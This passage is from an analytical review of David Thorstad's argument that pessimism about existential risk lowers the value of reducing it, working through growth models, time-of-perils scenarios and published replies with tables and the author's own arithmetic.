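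| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $3,000 to $150,000 |
| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

Two figures in the top row differ from those in the working paper. The paper prints $5.00 where its formula gives $0.50, and $13 where its limit on biological risk gives $25.

Thorstad compares these costs with those of the best global health charities, which are about $100 per life-year. At a total risk of 20%, the biosecurity project costs more per life-year than that in almost every case. Governments often value a life-year at tens of thousands of dollars, and by that standard the project is still good value if biological risk is near the top of the range. The correction therefore removes the project's huge advantage over other charitable work, but it doesn't show that the project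 is a waste of money.

Thorstad says that Millett and Snyder-Beattie were estimating the value of a cut in every century. But the formula he attributes to them counts only one century's catastrophes, which suggests a cut that lasts one century and is followed by complete safety. So the fairest comparison is with the corrected figures for a cut in this century alone. If the total risk is 20%, the 10,000 centuries at stake fall to five and the project costs 2,000 times as much per life-year; if the total risk is 1%, they fall to 100 and it costs 100 times as much (own arithmetic). For a cut in every century, a total risk of 20% raises the cost per life-year about 400-fold, while a total risk of 1% leaves it almost unchanged.

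Thorstad concludes that people who argue that existential risk is very high may have been "arguing on behalf of their opponents". By his own figures, however, this depends on which risk they mean. At a total risk of 20%, raising the expected number of biological catastrophes from 0.005 to 0.02 per century lowers the project's cost from $1,000 to $250 per life-year. Advocates of biosecurity therefore help their case when they argue that engineered pandemics are likely, but weaken it when they argue that humanity faces many other grave dangers.

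The same correction shrinks estimates of the number of future people. Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives assumes that one billion people live on Earth at a time for a billion years. It falls to four billion if the risk is 20% per century, and to about a trillion if the risk is 0.1%. Thorstad also corrects an estimate of 10^36 lives for a civilization spread across the Milky Way. Even at a risk of 20%, 4 × 10^25 lives remain, but only because he generously assumes that this population is spread evenly over time. A galactic civilization would take far longer to build than the four centuries that humanity could expect to survive at that risk.

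### Replies to the correction

Most replies have appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Mathers (2025) asked there whether leading organisations or longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) had answered Thorstad outside comment threads. Mathers also pointed out that the estimates might omit factors that would raise the expected number of future people, and that Thorstad had probably not looked as hard for these as for factors that would lower it.

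*Extinction risk and longtermism* agrees with Thorstad that removing some dangers is not enough if others remain, but argues that many of those dangers would not cause extinction. A nuclear war might kill most people but leave survivors whose descendants lasted until an asteroid or supervolcano killed them. If so, nuclear war adds to the background risk only through the chance that it would kill everyone or permanently prevent recovery. The background risk could therefore be much lower than a list of possible disasters suggests.

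*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a 2025 post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, accepts that background risk makes preventing a catastrophe less valuable but argues that prevention is still very valuable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state of almost no extinction risk and, if it could, a 10% chance that it would survive to get there after people prevent one catastrophe now. Prevention would then be about 100 times less valuable than if safety were certain to follow. But the post considers futures with as many as 10^52 people, and a hundredth of that number is still vast. The argument rejects Thorstad's assumption that the risk is constant, which rules out any chance of lasting safety, but does not challenge his arithmetic. The post adds that even a civilization that lasted only 10,000 years might create enormous value each year, whereas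 Thorstad's correction to the biosecurity estimate assumes the same ten billion people in every century.

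## When later centuries are worth more than this one

The Simple Model gives every century the same value, but later centuries may hold more people, who may live longer and better lives. Thorstad himself called the assumption of equal value "bonkers" in the discussion under his online summary. *High risk, low reward* replaces that assumption with several patterns of growth while keeping the risk constant. Growth makes prevention more valuable at every level of risk. It also breaks the exact cancellation, usually making prevention less valuable when risk is higher.

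### Linear, quadratic and cubic growth

Suppose that value grows linearly, so that this century is worth v, the next 2v, the one after that 3v, and so on. The value of surviving this century is then:

S = v[1 + 2(1 − r) + 3(1 − r)² + …]

We can find the sum by treating growth as a series of layers, each worth v per century (own derivation). One layer starts this century and another starts in every later century. Once humanity has survived the century in which a layer starts, that layer is worth v/r, as in the Simple Model. Compared with this century's layer, the next one counts with probability 1 − r, the one after with probability (1 − r)², and so on:

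S = (v/r) × [1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …] = (v/r) × (1/r) = v/r²

Cutting this century's risk r by a fraction f lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by fr, so it is worth fr × v/r² = fv/r.

Under quadratic growth the Nth century is worth N²v, and under cubic growth it is worth N³v. Multiplying the probability removed by the value of surviving gives:

Linear growth: fv/r

Quadratic growth: fv(2 − r)/r²

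Cubic growth: fv(r² − 6r + 6)/r³

The table gives Thorstad's figures for a 10% relative reduction, with the Simple Model added for comparison.

| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

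Every figure rises from one row to the next. With growth, people who survive this century start the next one richer than they started this one. At a risk of 20%, removing all of this century's risk is worth 5v under linear growth, 45v under quadratic growth and 605v under cubic growth.

The figures also fall from right to left, and more steeply in the lower rows. Compare cutting a 20% risk and a 0.2% risk by the same fraction. Cutting the 20% risk is worth a hundredth as much under linear growth, about 1/11,000 as much under quadratic growth, and less than a millionth as much under cubic growth. These ratios are my own calculations; Thorstad puts the quadratic factor at almost 10,000. Each gap would be a hundred times larger if both risks were cut by the same number of percentage points.

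When later centuries are worth more, high risk does more to lower the value of reducing it, because most of the value lies in distant centuries. Under cubic growth with a risk of 20%, the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries contribute most to the expected total. Each is worth over 2,000v, and humanity has about a 5% chance of surviving that long. If the risk is 0.2%, the largest contribution comes from around the 1,500th century, which humanity also has about a 5% chance of reaching but which is worth more than three billion v (own arithmetic). Higher risk leaves less time for value to grow, and that lost time matters more when value grows faster.

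Thorstad concludes from these models that pessimism about risk lowers the value of prevention, and that prevention cannot have astronomical value if the pessimist is right. The first conclusion holds for every power of growth, but the second depends on how fast value grows. In the online discussion, he suggested that his conclusions might hold even if value grew with the fourth or fifth power of time. At a risk of 20%, a 10% reduction would then be worth about 1,100v or 24,000v respectively (own arithmetic), which is no longer modest.

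### Exponential growth

Now suppose that value multiplies by a factor a every century. The chance of having survived shrinks by a factor of 1 − r over the same period, so each century contributes a(1 − r) times as much to the expected total as the century before it. If a(1 − r) is less than 1, the contributions shrink and the total is finite. If it is 1 or more, the sum diverges, meaning that it grows past any limit. We can write a as 1 + w, where w is the growth rate per century, and rearrange Thorstad's formula for a relative reduction:

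f(1 + w)rv/[r − w(1 − r)]

When growth is well below the risk, the value of the reduction is close to fv, as in the Simple Model, and pessimism about risk again matters little. If value grows by 1% a century, a 10% reduction is worth about 0.1v whether the risk is 10% or 20%. At a risk of 1%, growth almost offsets the risk, and the reduction is worth 10.1v. At 0.1%, growth outpaces the risk and the sum diverges.

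These growth rates are very slow. Thorstad's highest example is 20%, which the article once calls annual growth, although the formula applies it per century. That is about 0.18% a year, and growth of 0.22% a year is enough to make the sum diverge at a risk of 20% per century. Thorstad also mentions an estimate that output per person will grow by 2.1% a year this century, which would multiply it about eightfold. If value grew that fast forever, the sum would diverge unless the risk was above 87% per century (own arithmetic). Adamczewski makes the same point about population. Even at a risk of 50% per century, population would only have to double each century to offset the danger, and it more than tripled over the last century.

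We can't use a divergent sum to measure how much an action is worth, because the future has infinite expected value with or without the action. The sum diverges only if value keeps growing exponentially forever. Muñoz Morán proves in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* that the sum is finite if the risk settles at any level above zero and value levels off or grows as a power of time.

### Doubts about growth and the case for large populations

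Thorstad considers endless exponential growth implausible. Economic output has grown exponentially for only a few centuries, after a much longer period of slower growth. If output per person started at $12,000 and kept growing by 2.1% a year, it would pass $10^100 within 11,000 years. Adamczewski adds that if a civilization spreads through space at a fixed speed, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, so in the long run its resources can grow no faster than that.

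Even cubic growth requires people to keep settling new territory in every direction for many centuries. Thorstad doubts that they will want to, because leading demographic models project that the world's population will shrink. He also argues that value need not rise in proportion to wealth. Elon Musk is over a million times as rich as Thorstad, but his well-being isn't necessarily a million times as high. Without rapid population growth, exponential growth in income might therefore produce much slower growth in value.

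The argument that future populations could be very large rests on the resources beyond Earth. Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* describes two ways of using them. In the first, people live on Earth-like planets, with an average of 300 million people around each star. In the second, machines surround each star and capture its energy to run simulated minds. Tarsney uses an estimate from Bostrom that, in the second case, an average star could support the equivalent of 10^25 happy human lives at a time. That is about a million billion times Earth's present population, and it assumes that simulated minds can have experiences that matter.

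Demographic projections are good evidence against the first kind of growth, since they describe how many children people choose to have. They are weak evidence about the second, because copying a mind would not depend on anyone wanting to raise a family. The stronger reasons for doubt about simulated minds are that we don't know whether anyone will build them, whether they will be conscious or how soon they might exist.

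Thorstad's objections to endless growth don't rule out a large increase in value that later stops. Suppose value multiplies by eight each century for the next five centuries and then stays level. A 10% reduction in this century's risk is then worth about 1,100v if risk is a constant 20% per century, and about 3,200v if it is a constant 0.2% (own arithmetic). The higher risk still makes the reduction less valuable, but only by a factor of about three, compared with more than a million under cubic growth.

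### If the growth comes early

In the extreme case, all the growth happens at once. Suppose that this century is worth v and every later century is worth K times v, with the same risk throughout (own arithmetic, here and in the table below). Surviving this century secures v and leads to a future worth K times what the Simple Model would give it:

S = v + Kv(1 − r)/r

Multiplying by fr gives the value of a relative reduction:

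f[r + K(1 − r)]v

If K is one million, the risk is 20%, and the action cuts it by 10%, the action is worth about 80,000v. Humanity is no safer here than in the Simple Model and can still expect only four more centuries. But this century accounts for only 0.8 of those four, and the other 3.2 are worth a million times as much per century.

Making this century completely safe is worth just under Kv, so it still gains no more than about one century. But the century gained is a future one, so the gain is modest only if future centuries resemble our own. If they are worth far more, reducing risk now can be enormously valuable even if the risk stays high in every century.

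Higher risk also makes the reduction only slightly less valuable in this case. At a risk of 0.2%, the same reduction is worth 99,800v, so raising the risk a hundredfold, to 20%, lowers its value by only a fifth. The two effects of higher risk nearly cancel, as in the Simple Model, and the value falls only because humanity is more likely to die out before the next century begins.

The result depends on when the jump comes. If the first m centuries, counting this one, are worth v each and all later ones are worth Kv, a relative reduction is worth:

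f[1 − (1 − r)^m + K(1 − r)^m]v

The table gives the value of a 10% reduction when K is one million.

| Centuries before the jump | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80,000v | 98,000v | 99,800v |
| 10 | 10,700v | 81,700v | 98,000v |
| 50 | 1.5v | 36,400v | 90,500v |
| 100 | 0.1v | 13,300v | 81,900v |

A pessimist can still expect a great deal from a jump in value ten centuries away, but almost nothing from one a hundred centuries away. The timing matters much less for an optimist. Thorstad notes in his discussion of cubic growth that expansion needs to begin soon to help the case for prevention. But his models don't include an early jump, so he doesn't test the case where expansion does begin soon.

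The commenter who compared human survival to engineering raised this objection under Thorstad's summary. The commenter argued that people use so little of the Sun's energy that a century may eventually be worth more than a billion times as much as this one. A civilization might expand very quickly and then run out of room, so the commenter proposed logistic growth, which is nearly exponential at first and then levels off. Thorstad replied that he had not considered logistic growth and encouraged the commenter to work it out.

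Muñoz Morán's report counts in years and considers an action that cuts one year's risk by 0.01% of its level. If risk stays constant at about 20% per century, the action is worth 0.0001 times as much as the present year if each year has the same value, 0.07 times as much if value grows cubically, and 36 times as much if it grows logistically. The action is therefore about 360,000 times as valuable under logistic growth as under constant value, although the exact ratio depends on the chosen cap and how soon value approaches it. If risk later falls, the action is worth more under cubic growth than under logistic growth, because humanity then has time to benefit from the cubic growth.

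A defender of the astronomical value thesis does not need to be confident that a jump is coming. Even a 1% chance of a millionfold jump next century makes the 10% reduction worth about 800v at a risk of 20%. But K can be set as high as one likes, so a tiny probability of a huge jump can decide the result. Tarsney worries about arguments that depend on minuscule chances of astronomical gains. The case for an early jump is much stronger if its probability is based on evidence about what people could build within a few centuries, rather than merely being above zero.

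It may also be unrealistic to change K and leave r alone. Adamczewski points out that a single disaster might not destroy all the settlements around different stars, in which case a large population would face a low risk. But the technology that causes a sudden jump could itself be dangerous. Someone who expects it to raise risk this century but not later has more reason to value prevention, because there is more risk to remove and the future after this century would be no shorter.

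### Delayed expansion through space

Tarsney's model combines cubic growth with a delay. He uses it to compare spending $1 million on public health programmes, which he estimates would provide 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on work to prevent an existential catastrophe. To estimate the effect of the second, he assumes that if humanity devoted all its labour to surviving the next thousand years, it could raise its chance of success by at least one percentage point. The $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10^-14. He regards this as a very cautious figure.

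The value of surviving those thousand years comes from life on Earth and from a growing sphere of settled stars, whose edge moves outwards at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time at first, then more slowly once settlers have filled the Milky Way, because stars are scarcer beyond it. Each year there is also a constant chance of an event that cancels the benefit of having survived, such as a later extinction or the appearance of another civilization that would have filled the same space anyway. Tarsney notes that a constant chance, however small, eventually outweighs any growth that follows a power of time.

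A note in the published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* gives a break-even rate of about 0.000135 events a year, or 1.3% per century, below which prevention is worth more than public health. Starting settlement 500 years later lowers the break-even rate only to 0.000133, so optimists can largely ignore a delay of a few centuries. At a rate of 20% per century, however, a 500-year delay would cut the value of settlement by about two thirds (own arithmetic).

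The break-even rate applies only to the scenario with 300 million people per star. During the early, cubic phase, the value of settlement is proportional to the number of lives per star divided by the fourth power of the event rate. At 20% per century, settlement with 300 million people per star therefore adds only about 1/75,000 of the value of the health programmes. In the other scenario, with 10^25 lives per star, settlement adds more than ten billion times their value (own arithmetic, keeping Tarsney's other assumptions). The calculation favours prevention in one respect, because it assumes that every star produces its full value as soon as settlers arrive. Still, the gap between the scenarios is so large that the number of lives per star matters far more than whether growth is quadratic or cubic.

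### Catastrophes that leave some value behind

All these models assume that nothing of value follows a catastrophe. If what follows is worth C and surviving is worth S, preventing the catastrophe gains only S − C, and reducing the risk r by a fraction f is worth fr(S − C). With constant value, this equals fv − frC. For a given C, a higher risk lowers the value of prevention if C is positive and raises it if C is negative. If C is −5v, for example, a 10% reduction is worth 0.2v at a risk of 20% and 0.11v at 2% (own arithmetic). C could be positive if survivors partly rebuilt or if another worthwhile civilization took humanity's place. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* lists non-human animals, extraterrestrials and uncontrolled artificial intelligence as possible successors, but warns that they might settle space in worse ways than humans would. S could also be low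 or negative. Adamczewski gives the example of farming, in which people killed 65 billion chickens for meat in 2016, many after lives of severe suffering. If a future society treated powerless beings this way on a larger scale, its survival could do more harm than good, and growth would increase the harm.

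## Reductions that last and risk that falls

Most of the actions discussed so far reduce risk only in the present century. Others could reduce it for longer, such as founding an international agency that controls dangerous technologies for hundreds of years. Risk might also fall regardless of what people do now, if humanity survives long enough to become safer. A lasting reduction is worth surprisingly little to a pessimist if the danger never ends. But if risk will fall in the future, even a brief reduction now can be enormously valuable.

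### Reductions that last for centuries

Suppose an action removes all risk for N centuries, after which the old risk returns. One safe century is worth v, and N safe centuries are worth Nv, whatever the level of risk. *High risk, low reward* accepts that institutions founded today might reduce risk for several centuries, but that would be worth only several v. To gain a million v, people would have to remove all risk for a million centuries, and Thorstad doubts that any institution founded now will have successors millions of years from now.

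An action might instead remove a fraction f of the risk in every century, forever. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, and the value of the world rises by:

v/[(1 − f)r] − v/r = [f/(1 − f)] × v/r

At a risk of 20%, a permanent 10% reduction is worth 5/9 of v, because it lengthens the expected future from four centuries to about 4.6. A permanent 90% reduction takes the risk from 20% to 2% and is worth 45v. As the permanent reduction approaches 100%, its value grows without limit, and removing all risk forever would be infinitely valuable. Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do that.

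Pessimism now makes a difference even when we compare equal fractions. A permanent 10% reduction is worth about 56v if the risk is 0.2%, a hundred times as much as at 20%. The pessimist expects humanity to die out before most of the reduction can do any good. We can see this from the value of a reduction that lasts N centuries (own derivation):

[f/(1 − f)] × (v/r) × [1 − (1 − (1 − f)r)^N]

The last bracket is the probability that humanity dies out within N centuries despite the reduction. It is also the share of a permanent reduction's benefit that a reduction lasting N centuries provides. The table gives the value of a 10% reduction (own arithmetic).

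| How long the reduction lasts | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 10 centuries | 0.48v | 0.92v | 0.99v |
| 100 centuries | 0.56v | 4.7v | 9.2v |
| Forever | 0.56v | 5.6v | 56v |

Making the reduction permanent, rather than ten centuries long, adds less than a tenth of v when the risk is 20% and about 55v when it is 0.2%.

Muñoz Morán finds similar diminishing returns over shorter periods. He uses "persistence" to mean how long an action keeps reducing risk. A law restricting the computing power available for AI might last five years, until a new government repealed it, while a shield against asteroids might work for thousands. If risk is a constant 20% per century, a reduction that lasts fifty years is worth 47 times as much as one that lasts a single year. Extending it from fifty years to 500 multiplies its value by about six, but extending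 it from 500 years to 2,000 raises its value by only about half.

He suspects that few actions will reduce risk for more than fifty years. Political and technological changes may weaken their effects, and someone else would probably have done something similar eventually. If another government would have passed the same permanent safety law ten years later, passing it now gains only ten years of protection (own example).

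### A dangerous period followed by safety

Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is the best way to reconcile pessimism with the astronomical value thesis. The hypothesis goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that civilizations on many planets invent technologies powerful enough to destroy them. Some set limits on what people may do and get through the dangerous period safely, while others perish.

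Suppose that the dangerous period lasts N centuries, counting this one, with a risk of r in each. If humanity survives, the risk then falls permanently to a much lower level, r_l. By the Simple Model, a world that has just reached safety has a future worth:

V_SAFE = v(1 − r_l)/r_l

At a post-peril risk of 0.1%, this is 999v. To find the value of surviving the present century, we add what humanity can expect from the dangerous centuries to what it can expect afterwards. Surviving this century secures v. The remaining dangerous centuries add v(1 − r), v(1 − r)² and so on, up to v(1 − r)^(N−1), and the last of these probabilities is also the chance of reaching safety:

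S = v[1 − (1 − r)^N]/r + (1 − r)^(N−1) × V_SAFE

An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fr times this amount:

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_SAFE

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period, which is always less than fv. The second term is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety. Prevention can have astronomical value only if the second term is very large, which requires a short dangerous period and a very low risk afterwards. Thorstad's table gives the value of a 10% reduction when the risk during the dangerous period is 20%.

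| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

With two dangerous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.1%, the reduction is worth 16v. The text of both the 2022 working paper and the penultimate draft of the article gives 160 centuries for this case, but by the formula and the table, 160v requires a post-peril risk of 0.01%.

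If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the later level of risk hardly matters, because humanity has only about one chance in 70,000 of surviving that long (own arithmetic). Thorstad compares a dangerous weekend, when you have a 20% chance of dying each day, with a whole year at the same daily risk. If you survive the weekend, you will probably live a long and happy life, so it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving it. You will almost certainly not survive the year whatever you do, so you would do better to enjoy the time you have.

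Halving Saturday's risk would raise your chance of surviving the weekend from 64% to 72%. It would improve your chance of surviving the year by the same proportion, but that chance would still be less than one in a billion billion billion (own arithmetic).

The fall in risk also has to be permanent. In a comment on the forum version of his paper, Thorstad says it would be great news for longtermists if risk fell to a ten-thousandth of its present level within 200 years and never rose again. If risk starts at 20%, the 10% reduction would then be worth about 800v. But if every nine centuries at 0.1% were followed by another at 20%, the same reduction would be worth only about 1v, compared with 20v if this century were the only dangerous one (own arithmetic).

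If the danger eventually ends, a reduction in risk that lasts until then is worth much more than one that lasts a single century. Suppose that the risk is 20% per century for five centuries and 0.1% afterwards. Cutting it by 10% in this century alone is worth 8.3v, but cutting it by 10% in all five dangerous centuries is worth about 43v. With ten dangerous centuries, the figures are 2.8v and 30v (own arithmetic). An institution that reduces the risk would therefore only need to last until humanity was safe, rather than for millions of years, to be very valuable.

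### The level of risk at which prevention is most valuable

Thorstad notes that a higher risk during the dangerous period lowers the value of the world, and writes that the same trend appears in the value of reducing that risk. This is true only above a certain level. The second term of the formula depends on r through r(1 − r)^(N−1). If r is very low, there is little danger to remove this century, and if r is very high, humanity is unlikely to survive the dangerous centuries that follow. The rate of change of this expression with respect to r is (own derivation):

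(1 − r)^(N−2) × (1 − Nr)

This is positive when r is below 1/N and negative when r is above it, so the second term peaks at r = 1/N. The peak is at 50% with two dangerous centuries, 20% with five, and 5% with twenty. If this is the only dangerous century, the peak is at 100%, so higher risk always makes prevention more valuable. The table gives the full value of a 10% reduction when the post-peril risk is 0.1% (own arithmetic).

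| Risk during the dangerous period | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2v | 2v | 1.9v | 1.7v | 1.4v |
| 5% | 5v | 4.8v | 4.1v | 3.2v | 1.9v |
| 10% | 10v | 9v | 6.6v | 3.9v | 1.4v |
| 20% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 50% | 50v | 25v | 3.2v | 0.2v | 0.1v |

Ord's remark that there is no sweet spot therefore applies only to constant risk. A temporary danger has a sweet spot, and up to that level of risk, the ordinary view that likelier disasters are more worth preventing is right. If the danger lasts no more than six centuries, with the same risk in each, someone who accepts Ord's estimate of one in six has more reason to value prevention than someone with a lower estimate.

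The peak is easier to understand as a chance of reaching safety. At r = 1/N, humanity has a 25% chance of surviving two dangerous centuries and a 33% chance of surviving five. The chance never exceeds 37%, however many dangerous centuries there are. Higher risk during the dangerous period therefore makes prevention more valuable until humanity's chance of surviving it falls to about a third or a quarter. Beyond that, further increases in risk make prevention less valuable, because the added chance of later extinction outweighs the added danger that people could remove today.

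These figures assume that the pessimist expects the same risk in every dangerous century. As in the Simple Model, pessimism about this century alone always raises the value of a relative reduction, and pessimism about any later century, including those after the dangerous period, lowers it. For example, doubling the estimate of post-peril risk, r_l, halves V_SAFE, which makes up almost all the value of prevention when the dangerous period is short.

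### How much the pattern of risk matters

Thorstad's model allows for only one fall in risk. Muñoz Morán generalises it by letting the risk and the value of the world change every year. In one example, he assumes that the annual risk is 0.22% for the first hundred years (20% over the century) and 0.01% after that, and that the world ends after 10,000 years if nothing destroys it sooner. An action that halves the risk for the first five years is then worth 28.6 years of a world like ours. If the annual risk stayed at 0.22% forever, the same action would be worth 2.5 years (my arithmetic).

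He then compares four patterns of risk:

- constant risk;
- a single time of perils;
- two "great filters", which are dangerous periods with a safer one between them;
- exponential decay, in which risk falls gradually towards a minimum level.

He combines each pattern with five assumptions about how value grows, which makes twenty scenarios. The table gives the value of cutting risk by 0.01% of its level for fifty years. The unit is the value of one present year, which is v/100.

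| Pattern of risk | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0047 | 0.027 | 0.25 | 3.4 | 1,800 |
| Time of perils | 0.088 | 9.1 | 1,820 | 546,000 | 86,200 |
| Two great filters | 0.073 | 7.4 | 1,470 | 441,000 | 69,900 |
| Exponential decay | 0.005 | 0.031 | 0.33 | 5.6 | 2,030 |

A fall in risk matters most when value keeps growing for a long time. Assuming a time of perils instead of constant risk makes the action 19 times as valuable if value is constant, and about 160,000 times as valuable if value grows cubically. If growth is logistic, with most of the gains coming early before value levels off, the action becomes about 48 times as valuable.

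A second filter, another century of high risk, lowers the value of the reduction by only about 18%, because humanity still has a good chance of surviving it and reaching the safer period that follows. If the reduction lasts 2,000 years, a second filter raises its value by about 22% when value is constant, presumably because the action then reduces the risk in both filters.

By comparison, exponential decay raises the value of reducing risk by only 5% if value is constant, probably because risk falls too slowly in this scenario to help much before a catastrophe happens. Believing that humanity is gradually becoming safer may therefore barely change how much a pessimist should value reducing risk if the improvement takes many centuries.

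Several figures in Muñoz Morán's text are higher than those in his table. He writes that the time of perils makes prevention 11 million times as valuable under cubic growth as under constant value, but the table gives about 6 million. He also puts the highest value for a reduction lasting up to fifty years at two billion present years, but the table gives 546,000. Even so, a reduction that lasts fifty years is worth over 100 million times as much in the best scenario as in the worst.

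The low risk in these scenarios, 0.01% a year, may also be too high. A commenter on the version published by Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that employs Muñoz Morán, pointed out that this risk gives humanity about one chance in 10^43 of surviving another million years. The commenter thought this amounted to assuming that an advanced civilization cannot last. Muñoz Morán replied that he had little data to base the figure on and that a much lower one might be more realistic, though 0.01% a year already implies a 99% chance of surviving each century.

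Another commenter cited a guess by the researcher Carl Shulman that the long-run risk might be one in a million per century. With two dangerous centuries at 20% risk each, a 10% reduction in this century's risk would then be worth about 16,000v, compared with 1.6v if the post-peril risk were 1% (own arithmetic). Unless we have a reason to prefer one level of post-peril risk to another, the model can support almost any conclusion about the value of prevention.

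### Reasons to expect risk to fall

Pessimists usually think risk is high because people have invented technologies with unprecedented destructive power. Thorstad objects that future technologies will probably be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests risk will rise. His objection is strongest for dangers that persist as long as a technology exists, such as weapons that someone might use in any year. It is weaker for dangers that come from introducing a technology, since people have to introduce each technology safely only once. Even then, risk falls only if people stop inventing equally dangerous technologies.

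Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting risk to fall and finds none convincing. He leaves aside a fourth, that AI could end the dangerous period.

#### Growing wisdom

Sagan and Ord both argue that humanity has become powerful faster than it has become wise. Ord compares humanity to a child and suggests that it may become more patient, prudent and united as it grows up. Thorstad replies that neither explains why this should happen soon or how it would reduce risk so much. He takes unity as an example. If a country with 5% of the world's population became part of a united world, its government would be responsible for twenty times as many people, so existential risk would become at most twenty times as important to it. If risk fell in the same proportion, it would go from 20% to 1%, and even with only two dangerous centuries, a 10% reduction would be worth only 1.6v (own arithmetic).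 Governments could also become more patient by giving future generations formal representation, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

Unity could do more than Thorstad allows, because it would also remove dangers from rivalry between countries, such as arms races. But the best reply is that risk might fall without much more wisdom. *Duration of the time of perils* quotes an argument by Shulman that existential risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilization would stop biological threats, countries outside a nuclear war could survive the nuclear winter, and local production would let industry recover from disruption. Once these measures are cheap, they need only ordinary prudence. This case is more specific than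 Ord's, though it assumes that defences will improve faster than weapons.

#### Economic growth

Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model gives a reason for people to spend more on safety as they become richer. Each additional purchase then adds less to their well-being, while they have more to lose from a catastrophe. As *High risk, low reward* sets it out, the model divides workers between a sector that produces consumption, C, and one that produces safety, H. Each sector's output depends on its technology (A or B) and its number of workers (L_c or L_h):

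C = A^α × L_c

H = B^α × L_h

Risk = δ × C^ε/H^β

Here α, β, δ and ε are constants. If consumption doesn't raise risk much faster than safety work lowers it, and the benefit of extra consumption falls quickly enough as consumption grows, the best policy moves workers into safety fast enough to drive risk towards zero. Risk may rise for several centuries before it falls.

The required shift can be very large. Suppose that both sectors have equally good technology and that β and ε equal 1. Risk then depends only on the ratio of consumption workers to safety workers. If 1% of workers produce safety today and the risk is 20% per century, about two thirds of workers would be needed in safety to cut the risk to 0.1% (own arithmetic). Fewer would be enough if safety technology improved faster than consumption technology.

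Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has two main objections. First, the model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas pessimists mostly fear technologies such as AI and synthetic biology. Safety research can also be dangerous. For example, a technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it. Second, the model assumes that people allocate resources optimally. But safety benefits everyone, so each country would prefer to let others pay for it, and politicians facing an election have little reason to protect distant generations.

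A later paper by Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell gives the best reply to the first objection. In their model, risk depends on the level of technology, and people can give up consumption to reduce it. They find that risk can still rise and then fall under optimal policy. The second objection remains, and it is more serious for a pessimist. Many pessimists think risk is high now because the world spends far too little on safety, and a model of optimal policy gives them no reason to expect governments to do much better in future. Growing wealth may still lead governments to spend more on safety, but the increase may not be fast enough to end the danger within a few centuries.

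#### Settling space

A disaster on one planet might spare people on others, so Sagan, the astronomer Milan Ćirković and Elon Musk have argued that humanity should settle space to survive. Thorstad accepts that this would protect people from natural disasters, since two planets are very unlikely to suffer major asteroid impacts in quick succession. But natural disasters make up less than a thousandth of the total risk that Ord estimates. Most of the rest comes from human activity, and Thorstad doubts that a hostile AI or an engineered pandemic that killed everyone on Earth would spare a colony on Mars. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but people will not build them for millennia, and the model gives prevention little value if the dangerous period lasts that long.

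Matthew Rendall replies in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) that only a few settlements would have to survive. He argues that distance would make war between planets difficult and mostly pointless. A hostile AI or a harmful ideology could spread by radio, but only to people who were listening. Some groups would move to other planets to get away from everyone else or to preserve humanity, and they might cut off all communication. Rendall thinks even ten settlements within the solar system could include some that did this.

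A commenter objected that an AI capable of killing everyone on Earth could send automated probes to kill the settlers too. A spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years, and settlements there would be much more fragile than life on Earth. Rendall answered that an attacker would need strange motives to pursue isolated settlers, who might also see the probes coming. The commenter replied that an AI seeking every available resource would have the same reason to attack a colony on Pluto as an isolated island on Earth.

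They disagree about how much of the risk all the settlements would share. If ten settlements each faced an independent 20% risk per century, the chance of losing all of them in the same century would be one in ten million. But if a single catastrophe had even a 1% chance per century of reaching every settlement, the total risk would be at least 1%, however many settlements there were (own arithmetic). Rendall shows that some human-caused disasters might not reach everyone, but not that the shared risk would be well below 1%. The pessimist needs it to be that low for prevention to be worth much more than a century or two.

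## What uncertainty about future risk does to the result

The models so far give every future century a known level of risk. But nobody knows how dangerous the thirtieth century will be, and someone whose best estimate is 20% may still think the risk could be far lower. Using the average of the possible risks makes humanity's expected future look much too short. A longer expected future doesn't always make reducing risk more valuable, though, because the worlds with long futures may be those with little risk to remove this century.

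### Why the average risk gives the wrong answer

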